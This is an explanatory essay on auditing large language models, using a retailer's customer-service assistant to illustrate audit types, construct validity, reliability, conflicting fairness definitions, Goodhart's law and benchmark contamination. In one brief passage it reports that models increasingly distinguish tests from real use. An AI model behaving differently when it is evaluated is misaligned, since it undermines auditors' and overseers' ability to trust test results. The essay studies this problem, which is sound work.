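# Limits of auditing large language models: valid measures, credible auditors and harms beyond the model

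## What an audit of a language model is, and its three limits

An audit of a large language model is a systematic examination of evidence about the model, the company that makes it or a product that runs on it. The auditor compares the evidence with stated criteria and reaches a judgement that others can rely on. People who have a stake in the technology but cannot inspect it themselves want such judgements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) identify these people as users, policymakers, investors and insurers, and add that many important details are confidential and take an expert to interpret.

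### From training to product

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Its developer first collects and cleans an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the program makes predictions about these examples, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the program's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its internal units. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers refine the model for use by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. They alternate this work with tests until the results satisfy them, so tests shape a model well before an auditor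 examines it.

Someone has to combine the resulting model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful text, before it becomes a product. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to an interface and other tools. The company that builds the product may not be the one that trained the model. Suppose an online retailer rents access to a developer's model, builds a customer-service assistant on it and supplies the shop's refund and warranty rules. The retailer then asks an auditor to certify that its "customer-service model" is truthful.

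A machine with one specified job is easier to audit than a language model. For a program that looks for fractures in X-rays, the auditor can gather X-rays with known diagnoses and count the program's mistakes. The model behind the retailer's assistant also writes code, translates and drafts letters for other customers, and its developer knows little about most of those uses. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) observe that audits of technical systems were developed for specific functions in well-defined settings, and conclude that such audits need significant changes before they can capture the risks of language models. They also note that larger models have shown abilities their makers did not predict, and that some models keep changing as they receive new data, so one inspection before release is not enough.

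### What counts as an audit, and who counts as a third party

People use the word "audit" for very different activities. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, find a technical usage, in which an audit verifies compliance, and an older one from social science. Government economists developed the original "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing, and researchers who probe a platform for bias from the outside still use the term in a similar sense. Using Twitter as an example, Hartmann and colleagues ask how an audit of the platform differs from ordinary research on it. One answer, from *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), is that an effective external audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, so that others can act on it. By that standard, many published tests of language models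 are evaluations rather than audits.

An evaluation is any activity that measures or describes what a model or system does. One common tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that gives different models comparable scores. In red-teaming, testers try inputs, often hostile ones, to find some that make the model misbehave. An auditor may use all of these and also verify particular claims, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training.

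In a compliance audit, the auditor compares conduct or a product with a predefined standard, whereas in a risk audit the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. Mökander and colleagues argue that compliance audits alone give too little assurance for language models, because hardly any accepted standards existed when they wrote and because the same model is used in sectors with different rules. The retailer's auditor has a similar problem, because no existing standard of truthfulness covers everything that an assistant might write. An advertising slogan, a medical warning and a joke, for example, are not true or false in the same way.

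Auditors also differ in their relation to the company. Hartmann and colleagues call an audit first-party if the developer's own staff conduct it, second-party if a contractor does, and third-party only if the auditor has no contract with the developer, as with journalists, academics, regulators and campaign groups. Brundage and colleagues and American state law use "third-party" more widely, for any auditor that is neither the developer nor a customer of the developer, whoever pays the fee. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to retain an independent third party as their auditor, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Hartmann and colleagues would class that auditor as a second party, so the term "third-party" does not by itself establish that an auditor has no contract with the developer.

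### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues divide the work into three audits, each of which examines something different. They argue that auditing finished products is not enough, even though harm depends on context, because some faults arise earlier in the supply chain. For example, the company selling the product cannot find or fix a fault in the training data.

| Audit | Object | Evidence that goes in | Judgement that comes out |
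|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's organisation | Internal documents, premises and staff; training data and objectives | Whether accountability, risk management and quality control are adequate |
| Model | The trained model, before release | The model and its parameters; training data; benchmark scores and other test results | What the model can and cannot do |
| Application | A product built on the model | Inputs and outputs; user instructions and public claims; interviews with users; monitoring after launch | Whether the purpose is lawful and suits the model, and whether the effects on people are acceptable |

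The governance auditor reviews the developer's management structures, compiles a dated record of design choices, training data and tests, and maps who is responsible for what. To support this kind of audit, Mökander and colleagues cite a study of commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved them after the findings came out. Mökander and colleagues take the speed of the repair as a sign that risk management had been inadequate. They recommend audits in which company and auditor cooperate, so the case is a little awkward for their argument, because the pressure came from outsiders who published an embarrassing result.

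They propose that the model audit cover at least four properties: performance across many tasks, robustness to unexpected or hostile input, information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness. They chose properties that are relevant to social risks, carry over to later products and can be measured. They left unjust discrimination off the list because what counts as unjust varies with the setting and the jurisdiction. They leave most of that question to the application audit, where the auditor knows how the model is used.

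The three audits are meant to inform one another. The model auditor passes a list of known weaknesses to the application auditor, who checks whether the retailer took them into account. Records of how the assistant behaves in use go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a procedure for using them. The full governance report goes to the developer's management and usually stays private, but Mökander and colleagues want at least a summary of application audits made public.

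The retailer's request involves two layers, the model and the product built on it, and the auditor could examine either one. Truthfulness is on the list for model audits, but the shop's customers use the product, which also includes the refund rules and any other software the retailer has added. A finding about the model does not automatically apply to the product.

### From a concept to a consequence

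Whichever object the auditor picks, the certificate depends on a chain of six links: a concept, a measure of it, a test result, a claim about use, the auditor's opinion, and the consequence when people act on that opinion. A fault in any link weakens the links after it.

Truthfulness needs a definition before any testing starts. Mökander and colleagues distinguish the average frequency of falsehoods from the seriousness of the worst ones. For example, one assistant might misstate a delivery time every day, while another invents a right to a refund only twice a year but costs somebody money each time. Which assistant counts as more truthful depends on which measure the auditor chooses, and a reader of the certificate may have assumed the other measure.

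The auditor next needs a measure. One existing option is TruthfulQA, a benchmark that gives a percentage score for answers to 817 questions in 38 subject areas, including health and politics. Mökander and colleagues warn that even a strong score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised domain, and a single shop's refund rules are highly specialised. The auditor could instead write new questions about refunds, but someone would then have to decide what the right answer is where the rules are ambiguous, and how to score an assistant that declines to answer.

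A sound measure can still yield a misleading test result. If the developer trained the model on the benchmark's questions, the score is too high. Models sometimes respond differently to identical inputs, so a second run may produce a different score. The test situation can also matter. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, that varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. Leading models behaved differently depending on the identity, though the effects were small on average.

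The auditor has to infer from the result how the assistant will behave in use, because the retailer wants to know what it will tell real customers next month. Those customers will write angry, misspelt and half-relevant messages that no test author thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. The retailer may also revise its rules and the developer may update the model, and Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They also name an "abstraction error", the mistake of judging a whole system by one component, such as the model.

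The auditor signs an opinion, so readers need a reason to trust the auditor. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point to clear precedents for auditors compromised by their dependence on the companies that select, pay or employ them, and for auditors who struggle to get access. Even an honest and competent auditor can be misunderstood. Brundage and colleagues report a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing between the public, who believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and auditors, whose mandate is more limited. Similarly, the retailer's customers may take the certificate to mean that the assistant is always right, when the auditor may mean only that one version of it made few errors on one set of questions.

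The last limit concerns what the retailer does after the audit. It could launch the assistant despite an unfavourable report. It could also display a favourable report so prominently that customers stop checking the assistant's answers, which would make the remaining errors more harmful. If the assistant is truthful, the retailer may decide that it needs fewer people to answer the telephone, and making the assistant more accurate would not prevent that.

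### The three limits named in 2023

Mökander and his co-authors Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi favour auditing. They end their proposal with three limits that they say apply to any audit of a language model.

The first limit is conceptual and concerns construct validity, the degree to which a metric measures what it is supposed to measure. Concepts such as fairness and truthfulness depend heavily on context, and a simple score captures little of what people weigh in real cases. Some definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other. A metric can also lose its value once developers start to aim for it. Mökander and colleagues still see a role for measurement. Courts decide what is true and false every day even though philosophers disagree about truth, and some measures are better than others even if none is perfect.

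The second limit Mökander and colleagues describe is institutional. An audit procedure is only as good as the body that carries it out, and in 2023 there were no established bodies to audit language models independently. They sketch five possible arrangements, from private firms to an international organisation, and leave the choice open. Meanwhile, they warn, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its system has been audited, and such claims may do harm.

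The third limit is practical, because some risks cannot be addressed by changing the technology. Their example is automation. A model that translates well may put translators out of work even though nothing is wrong with the model. Building a worse one would sacrifice the benefits, so they leave the speed of automation, and the distribution of its gains, to social and political reform. This limit differs from their other point, that some risk always remains. Misuse is hard to prevent because a defender has to close every gap while an attacker needs only one, but those gaps are technical problems that the defender can work on.

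On the six-link chain, the first limit lies between concept and measure, the second at the auditor's opinion and the third at the consequence. None of the three is specifically about the middle of the chain, where a result has to hold up outside the test, although the authors insist on monitoring products after release, which partly addresses that problem.

Since 2023, outside audits have moved from proposal into law. The Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028, and in September 2026 California created a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This makes it harder to infer from test results how a model will behave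 in real use. Auditors have not kept up with these changes. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that rigorous auditing of the leading developers, as they define it, did not yet exist, and in September Krywko still found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

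## How a concept such as truthfulness becomes a number

The retailer's auditor may report that the assistant is "94% truthful". Anyone relying on that figure needs to know what the auditor counted, because truthfulness can't be observed directly. Political scientists have long had the same difficulty measuring democracy and ideology. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted a measurement framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier for use with generative AI. Its four levels are a background concept, a systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements themselves.

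### From an idea to a score

The background concept is everything people mean by a word. Truthfulness can mean never stating a falsehood, never misleading by omission, admitting ignorance, or saying only what one believes. These meanings overlap, but an assistant could satisfy one and fail another.

Wallach and colleagues use the term systematisation for narrowing this collection of meanings to one explicit definition. The definition has to connect the concept to things an observer can see, name the variables to count, called indicators, and give a rule for combining them. Their running example is text that demeans social groups, with indicators such as the number of times an output likens a group to an animal. For the shop, the auditor might define truthfulness as agreement between what the assistant tells customers and the shop's rules on the day of the conversation. One indicator would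 count statements that contradict a rule. Another would count omissions that matter to the customer, such as failing to mention that the shop refunds only unopened goods. The auditor also has to decide whether one expensive falsehood outweighs ten trivial ones.

In the next step, operationalisation, the auditor builds the instruments: test questions, an answer key, guidelines for the people who label the answers, and a formula for the final score. The choice of labellers matters because the shop's refund staff know the rules, customers know what would mislead them, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) probably cost least but may need more training. The auditor then decides which population of conversations the score should describe, draws a sample from it and applies the instruments.

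Suppose the sample contains 500 conversations. In 30 of them the assistant makes a false statement, and in another 45 it says nothing false but leaves out an important condition. The assistant is truthful in 94% of conversations if the definition of truthfulness excludes only false statements, but in 85% if it also excludes these omissions.

Wallach and colleagues distinguish conceptual debates, about whether the definition reflects what people care about, from operational debates, about whether the instruments fit the definition. For example, a consumer group doesn't need to read any scoring code to argue that omissions should count as untruthful, and an engineer with no view on omissions can still find a bug in the code.

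### What gets lost without a definition

Developers of tests for machine learning often go straight from the background concept to the instruments, according to Wallach and colleagues. Two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, come with only broad definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped to build them had to rely on their own understanding. One crowdworker might count a factually true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another does not, in which case the score mixes both views.

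The same would happen if the shop's auditor asked people to mark "untruthful" answers. Some labellers would count omissions as untruthful and others would not. Their disagreement would look like carelessness in the results, although each labeller was applying their own definition consistently. Hiring more labellers would make the average more stable but would not make it clearer what the average measures.

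Policymakers and members of the affected groups will find it hard to contest how a concept is defined if the definition is visible only in labelling instructions or a scoring program. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, gives the example of hate speech, which one can define as speech that promotes violence or as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing.

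Benchmark scores are also hard to compare when the concept being measured is poorly defined. The paper introducing MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, describes its subject as problem-solving, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to research. People use both benchmarks to judge "mathematical reasoning", but the two do not measure the same skill. Wallach and colleagues grant that such benchmarks usually involve some light definition of the concept. Yet scores on some of them correlate with how often particular numbers appear in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, by Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, finds that developers of unfairness metrics also often neglect to define what they are measuring.

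An auditor needs a stronger justification for a test than an engineer comparing two drafts of a model, because the people who rely on the auditor's opinion will never see the test and can judge the score only by its name. Some developers reply that existing tests roughly work and that everyone uses them, which may be good enough for the engineer.

### How psychologists learned to test a test

*Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* recounts that until about 1950, researchers treated validity as a fixed statistical property of a test. They checked whether the test's scores agreed with some other measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with cases where no other measure is good enough to serve as the standard. For example, if a psychologist checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, the ratings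 may be no better than the test.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed that researchers define a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a set of regularities that link it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers then test the predictions that follow from the network. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, it correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results make anxiety seem a much better interpretation than ambition, though no single result established it.

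Cronbach and Meehl thought that validity was a matter of degree and that it depended on a shared definition. If one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test is valid and the other that it is not. By this reasoning, a customer who regards a misleading omission as a lie has no reason to accept the 94% figure.

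Forty years later, the testing researcher Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test. He described two ways an interpretation can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow, as when every question to the shop's assistant is about refunds and none is about warranties. In construct-irrelevant variance, something the test isn't meant to measure affects the score. If the auditor copies the questions word for word from the shop's rules, an assistant can do well by matching phrases.

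Michael Kane, another testing theorist, turned this into a procedure. The tester writes out the argument that leads from the score to the decision, lists its assumptions and gathers evidence for the doubtful ones. Messick reports that Kane examined seven assumptions for a test that assigned students to remedial algebra or calculus, but that none of them covered the scoring structure. A total score can hide weakness in one algebra skill behind strength in another. Similarly, a total score for the shop's assistant could hide bad warranty advice behind excellent delivery advice.

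In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas into computer science, where researchers mostly checked whether a system predicted new data well. They argue that many of the harms that researchers attribute to unfair systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. Researchers are still discussing how well psychology's methods suit language models. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach for capabilities such as reasoning, because researchers have not yet agreed on what such terms mean for a model. Running one model through many benchmarks is also far easier than testing the same volunteers on many constructs. He would start from a theory of human abilities, though he concedes that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently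 in a model than in a person.

Psychology's record is a reason for caution. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Construct validity has also received limited attention in AI evaluation practice, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

### The evidence an auditor would need

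Researchers classify evidence for validity in slightly different ways. The table applies five common kinds to the shop's assistant. Of these, ecological validity relates most closely to everyday use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, groups it with predictive validity because both concern a test's relevance to real settings.

| Kind of validity | Question | Evidence for the shop's assistant |
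|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks and scoring cover every important part of the concept, and only that? | A written definition; a list matching each shop rule to test questions; review by refund staff and customers |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with sound measures of the same concept? | Independent expert ratings of the same answers, or results from a question set that others have validated |
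| Discriminant | Are the scores distinct from measures of other things? | Ratings of politeness, fluency and length for the same answers |
| Predictive | Do the scores forecast outside events that should be related? | Later complaints, and refunds that staff had to correct |
| Ecological | Do the tasks and conditions resemble actual use? | Real customer messages, with their spelling mistakes, put to the complete product |

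A case from American health care shows how such checks can expose a bad measure. Hospitals wanted to offer extra support to the patients with the greatest needs, and several models used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But patients with poor access to care cost less because they receive less of it. Jacobs and Wallach describe an analysis by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. The correlation with race suggested that the model was measuring something besides need, which is a discriminant failure. The score also failed a predictive check, because Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. Testing only how well the model forecast costs would have missed both problems.

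Convergent evidence can mislead an auditor if both measures have the same flaw. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes. When two measures disagree, an auditor cannot tell from the disagreement alone where the error lies. Cronbach and Meehl note that it could be in either test or in the idea of the construct.

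### Reliability and its effect on the evidence

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. An answer key with the wrong refund period will produce the same wrong score every time, so the score can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. Averaging many readings removes only random error. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler, where the average of many measurements approaches the true height if the ruler is unbiased.

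A measure can also be unreliable. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Unreliable scores also make the evidence for validity look weaker than it is. Suppose an auditor tests several dozen shop assistants on a truthfulness benchmark and then has staff check how often each one informs real customers correctly. Random error in either set of figures blurs the relation between them. Classical test theory gives the size of the effect, which statisticians call attenuation:

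observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Here x is the benchmark score and y is the result of the staff's checks. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than random error. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the auditor will observe a correlation of about 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or 0.35. Someone who saw only that number might dismiss a benchmark that tracks truthfulness fairly well. With these reliabilities, the auditor would observe a correlation of only about 0.59 even if the true correlation were perfect.

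An auditor can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same AI model grades both sets of answers and misses the same kind of falsehood in each, the observed correlation may be too high instead of too low. Sampling error also makes the estimate unreliable when the auditor has tested only a few assistants. Finally, the corrected figure describes a benchmark without random error, but the retailer has to decide using the noisy one.

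### Are the consequences part of validity?

Messick counted the social consequences of using a test as part of the evidence for its validity. He argued that the meaning of a score already involves values, since labels such as "intelligence" and "competence" are not neutral. But he held that harmful consequences count against validity only when they come from a flaw in the measurement, such as a test that underrepresents the concept or scores that vary for irrelevant reasons. He treated the harmful effects of an accurate test as a problem of social policy.

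Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offered a much simpler definition that leaves out consequences. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. In a passage quoted by Shepard (2016) in *Evaluating test validity*, they acknowledged that claiming validity in this sense does not mean claiming reliability, predictive adequacy or absence of bias.

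Shepard objects to defining validity without regard to a test's use, because courts and the public take "valid" to mean "adequate for its purpose". In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select people for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black applicants, and the company had no evidence that they related to job performance. Even if the tests measured intelligence well, they could still have been the wrong basis for that decision. Shepard defends the definition that the American professional associations for testing adopted in 2014, under which validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

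Freiesleben, drawing partly on Borsboom, makes the reasonable objection that if validity includes ethics and practical effects, as it does in the broad view, it becomes hard to say where anyone has established it. But he also finds the causal definition hard to apply to language models, because it requires that an attribute such as reasoning really exist inside the model. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for fairly narrow things, such as a particular landmark or addition, but he does not consider this sufficient for complex capabilities.

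This disagreement is partly about the word "validity", and an auditor could report accuracy and consequences separately under either definition. But the choice of definition affects who has to examine the consequences. If customers lose money because the test ignored omissions, then under Messick's rule that is a fault in the measurement, and the auditor has to investigate it. Under the simpler definition, the loss falls outside validity and may go unexamined unless someone else is responsible for investigating it. The 2014 definition seems the better fit for audits because people will act on the auditor's opinion.

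### Two reasonable definitions of fairness that conflict

Someone who disputes the definition of truthfulness can usually ask the auditor to count something else as well. But meeting one reasonable definition of fairness can make it impossible to meet another.

Suppose the retailer also uses the model to flag refund requests that look fraudulent, and the auditor examines 1,000 requests from each of two groups of customers. The base rate, meaning the share of requests that are fraudulent, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the fraudulent requests (the true-positive rate) and 20% of the honest ones (the false-positive rate). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent.

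| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest but flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Precision | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | 160 / 320 = 0.50 |

The model makes errors at equal rates in the two groups, which is one definition of fairness, but four out of five flagged customers in group A are committing fraud, compared with half in group B. The retailer could equalise precision by cutting the false-positive rate in group B to 5%. That would leave 40 honest customers flagged in group B and raise precision there to 0.80, but honest customers in group A would then be four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. As long as the base rates differ and the model flags some honest people, no adjustment can equalise the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and precision at the same time.

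Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low-risk more often than Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that among defendants scored as high-risk, Black and white defendants were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements could be true. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about values, and that the mathematical form of the debate hid this from the people with most at stake.

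The auditor therefore has to choose which errors matter most, and to whom. The auditor also has to examine the base rates. If the shop's staff investigate group A more often, they will find more fraud there, and the gap between 50% and 20% will be partly due to the extra investigations.

It is less clear who has the right to choose the definition. Where the law prescribes one, the auditor can apply it. Elsewhere, technical skill lets the auditor work out what each group loses under each definition, but it doesn't give the auditor the right to trade one group's interests against another's. The retailer is responsible for its product, but it also has money at stake. Wallach and colleagues want affected people to take part before the definition is settled, though they do not say who should decide if the participants disagree. The most defensible course is probably for the retailer to choose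 publicly after hearing from customers, and for the auditor to publish the results under both definitions and state who chose between them.

### When the measure becomes a target

Even a good definition may stop being useful once developers know about it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure ceases to be a good metric when it becomes a target. A score is useful because it usually correlates with something people want, but developers may find ways to raise the score without improving what people want.

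Suppose the shop's assistant handles 1,000 questions, answering 900 correctly and 60 falsely and declining 40. The developer then trains it to reduce the share of false answers. Given the same questions, the new version answers 600 correctly and 20 falsely and declines 380. A certificate based on the share of false answers would record a large improvement, from 6% to 2%, even though the assistant now answers 300 fewer questions correctly.

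Jacobs and Wallach describe the same effect in schools that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores. Schools manipulated the figures, and teachers narrowed their lessons to what the test covered. Not every response to a target is harmful, though. Cronbach and Meehl cite work on coaching, which holds that a test still measures what it should if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but is a poor measure of intellectual ability if only the scores improve.

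The shop's auditor can apply the same check by keeping some questions secret and tracking a second measure that the developer did not train for, such as the number of customers who received a correct answer. This helps for a while, but developers will start to aim for the second measure too if certificates also depend on it.

### Is an imperfect measure good enough?

Realist philosophers hold that there is a single truth, at least about the natural world, while relativists hold that truth depends on conventions and context. Mökander and colleagues take a pragmatist position and judge a definition by how well it works in practice. They accept imperfect measures as long as some are better than others.

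The history of the thermometer, which Cronbach and Meehl use for another purpose, is good evidence that people can improve a measure before they agree on what it measures. People began with a vague notion of temperature based on touch. They noticed that mercury expanded when things felt hotter, that observers agreed more about the mercury than about the feeling, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, physicists worked out a theory that explained why. By then, people trusted the thermometer over the sense of touch that had first seemed to confirm it.

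Much of this applies to the shop's assistant. A realist and a relativist can both accept that the shop allows returns for 30 days. Nobody needs a theory of truth to see that a set of questions that covers omissions, gives stable results and predicts complaints is better than one that does none of these things.

Pragmatism carries over less well to fairness. No experiment can show that equal precision is better than equal error rates, because that is a choice between values and depends on whose errors one minds more. Pragmatism can still correct a measure that fails by its makers' own standard. The health-care models, for example, were supposed to find the neediest patients, but they relied on cost, which was a bad guide to need whatever one thinks about justice.

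Mökander and colleagues' comparison with courts is only partly reassuring. Courts have public authority, rules of evidence and appeals, and a private auditor who settles on a definition of truthfulness may have none of them. An imperfect measure may also be worse than none if people trust it too much.

The pragmatist argument is therefore strongest when the auditor makes a modest claim. Wallach and colleagues say that measurement theory will often reveal an evaluation's shortcomings, and they value it as a way to state precisely what an instrument measures. The shop's auditor could certify that the assistant made no false statement about the shop's rules in 94% of 500 sampled conversations, and add that the figure falls to 85% if omissions count. A customer can understand and dispute that statement, but not a bare score of "94% truthful".

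## What reviews and trials show about existing tests

Most auditors will rely on published benchmarks rather than write every test question themselves, so any fault in a benchmark becomes a fault in the auditor's opinion. *Measuring what Matters*, the review mentioned above, examined how common such faults are by having 29 experts read the papers that introduced 445 benchmarks.

### How well researchers build benchmarks

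The team started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. To qualify, a paper had to concern what language models can do, report results from an actual test, use only text or images, and introduce a new or substantially changed test. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, applied the first three criteria and cut the set to 522. The experts then applied all four by hand and kept 445. The team had checked the model's choices against human ones on only 50 papers, so the model may have discarded some suitable papers without anyone noticing.

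For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the concept, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the concept | 78.2% |
| A contested definition (among those with a definition) | 47.8% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Random sampling of tasks, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
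| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Going by the first figure, benchmark developers skip the definition less often than Wallach and colleagues imply. But nearly half of the definitions they give are for concepts, such as harmlessness, that people define in many ways or can't define clearly.

Convenience sampling means taking whatever questions are easy to get. The review reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used only this method and "another" 27.0% used it in part, though elsewhere it gives 27.0% as the total. Convenience sampling can distort scores in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

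The lack of statistical tests is easier to fix. If the shop's assistant makes no false statement in 94% of 500 sampled conversations, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way. A rival that scores 92% on a separate sample of 500 could easily be just as good, but someone who saw only the two percentages would probably pick the first.

The reviewers' measurements were not very reliable either. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a question with two possible answers, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. It is fairly easy to check whether a paper reports a statistical test, but deciding whether a definition is "contested" takes judgement, so the 47.8% figure is less reliable than the 16.0% figure. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies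 release without peer review.

The team makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the concept.
2. Measure that concept and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

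On the second point, for example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured data format such as JSON. A model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong loses the mark, so the team suggests testing the formatting skill separately. The recommendations are sensible, but they come from reading and discussing papers. The review did not test whether benchmarks that follow them predict anything better.

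### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included its questions or close variants of them. The model may then recall answers it was supposed to work out. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, because developers collect training text from across the internet, including pages that contain benchmarks. Goodhart's law can have a similar effect even if no question leaks, because developers keep the methods that happen to suit a popular benchmark. Reusing data from earlier benchmarks, as 42.6% of the reviewed benchmarks did, adds to the risk.

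In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to write code that fixes each of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. OpenAI published the test in August 2024, and companies began routinely reporting scores on it when they released new models. Eighteen months after publication, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

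*Measuring what Matters* advises developers to keep some questions secret, to check for contamination when they create the benchmark, and to consider tasks that a program can generate afresh. Secret questions have a drawback for auditing, because outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good.

### What a table of scores can reveal about abilities

Combining many flawed benchmarks might cancel out their faults. Psychologists do something similar when they infer a person's abilities from many test results. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025), who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, examined whether this approach works for language models.

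The usual tool is a latent factor model, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error:

score on a test = (weight 1 × ability 1) + (weight 2 × ability 2) + … + error

The researcher supplies only the scores, and a program searches for the weights and abilities that best explain which scores rise and fall together. If one ability has large weights on the mathematics tests and small ones on the history tests, the researcher may call it mathematical ability.

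This method has a particular weakness with language models. Larger models, those with more parameters (adjustable weights), tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost all scores rise together and a single factor that closely follows size can explain most of the pattern. Kearns points to two earlier studies as likely examples. One, of 29 models, found a factor labelled "comprehension" that had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. The other, of 591 models, found a factor labelled "artificial general ability" that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

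Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. First, it includes size explicitly, so that each ability depends partly on the number of parameters:

ability = (coefficient × log of parameter count) + remainder

Second, it replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − b)))

Here c is the score from guessing, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. If a test has two options per question, c is 0.5, so even a very weak model should get about half the answers right.

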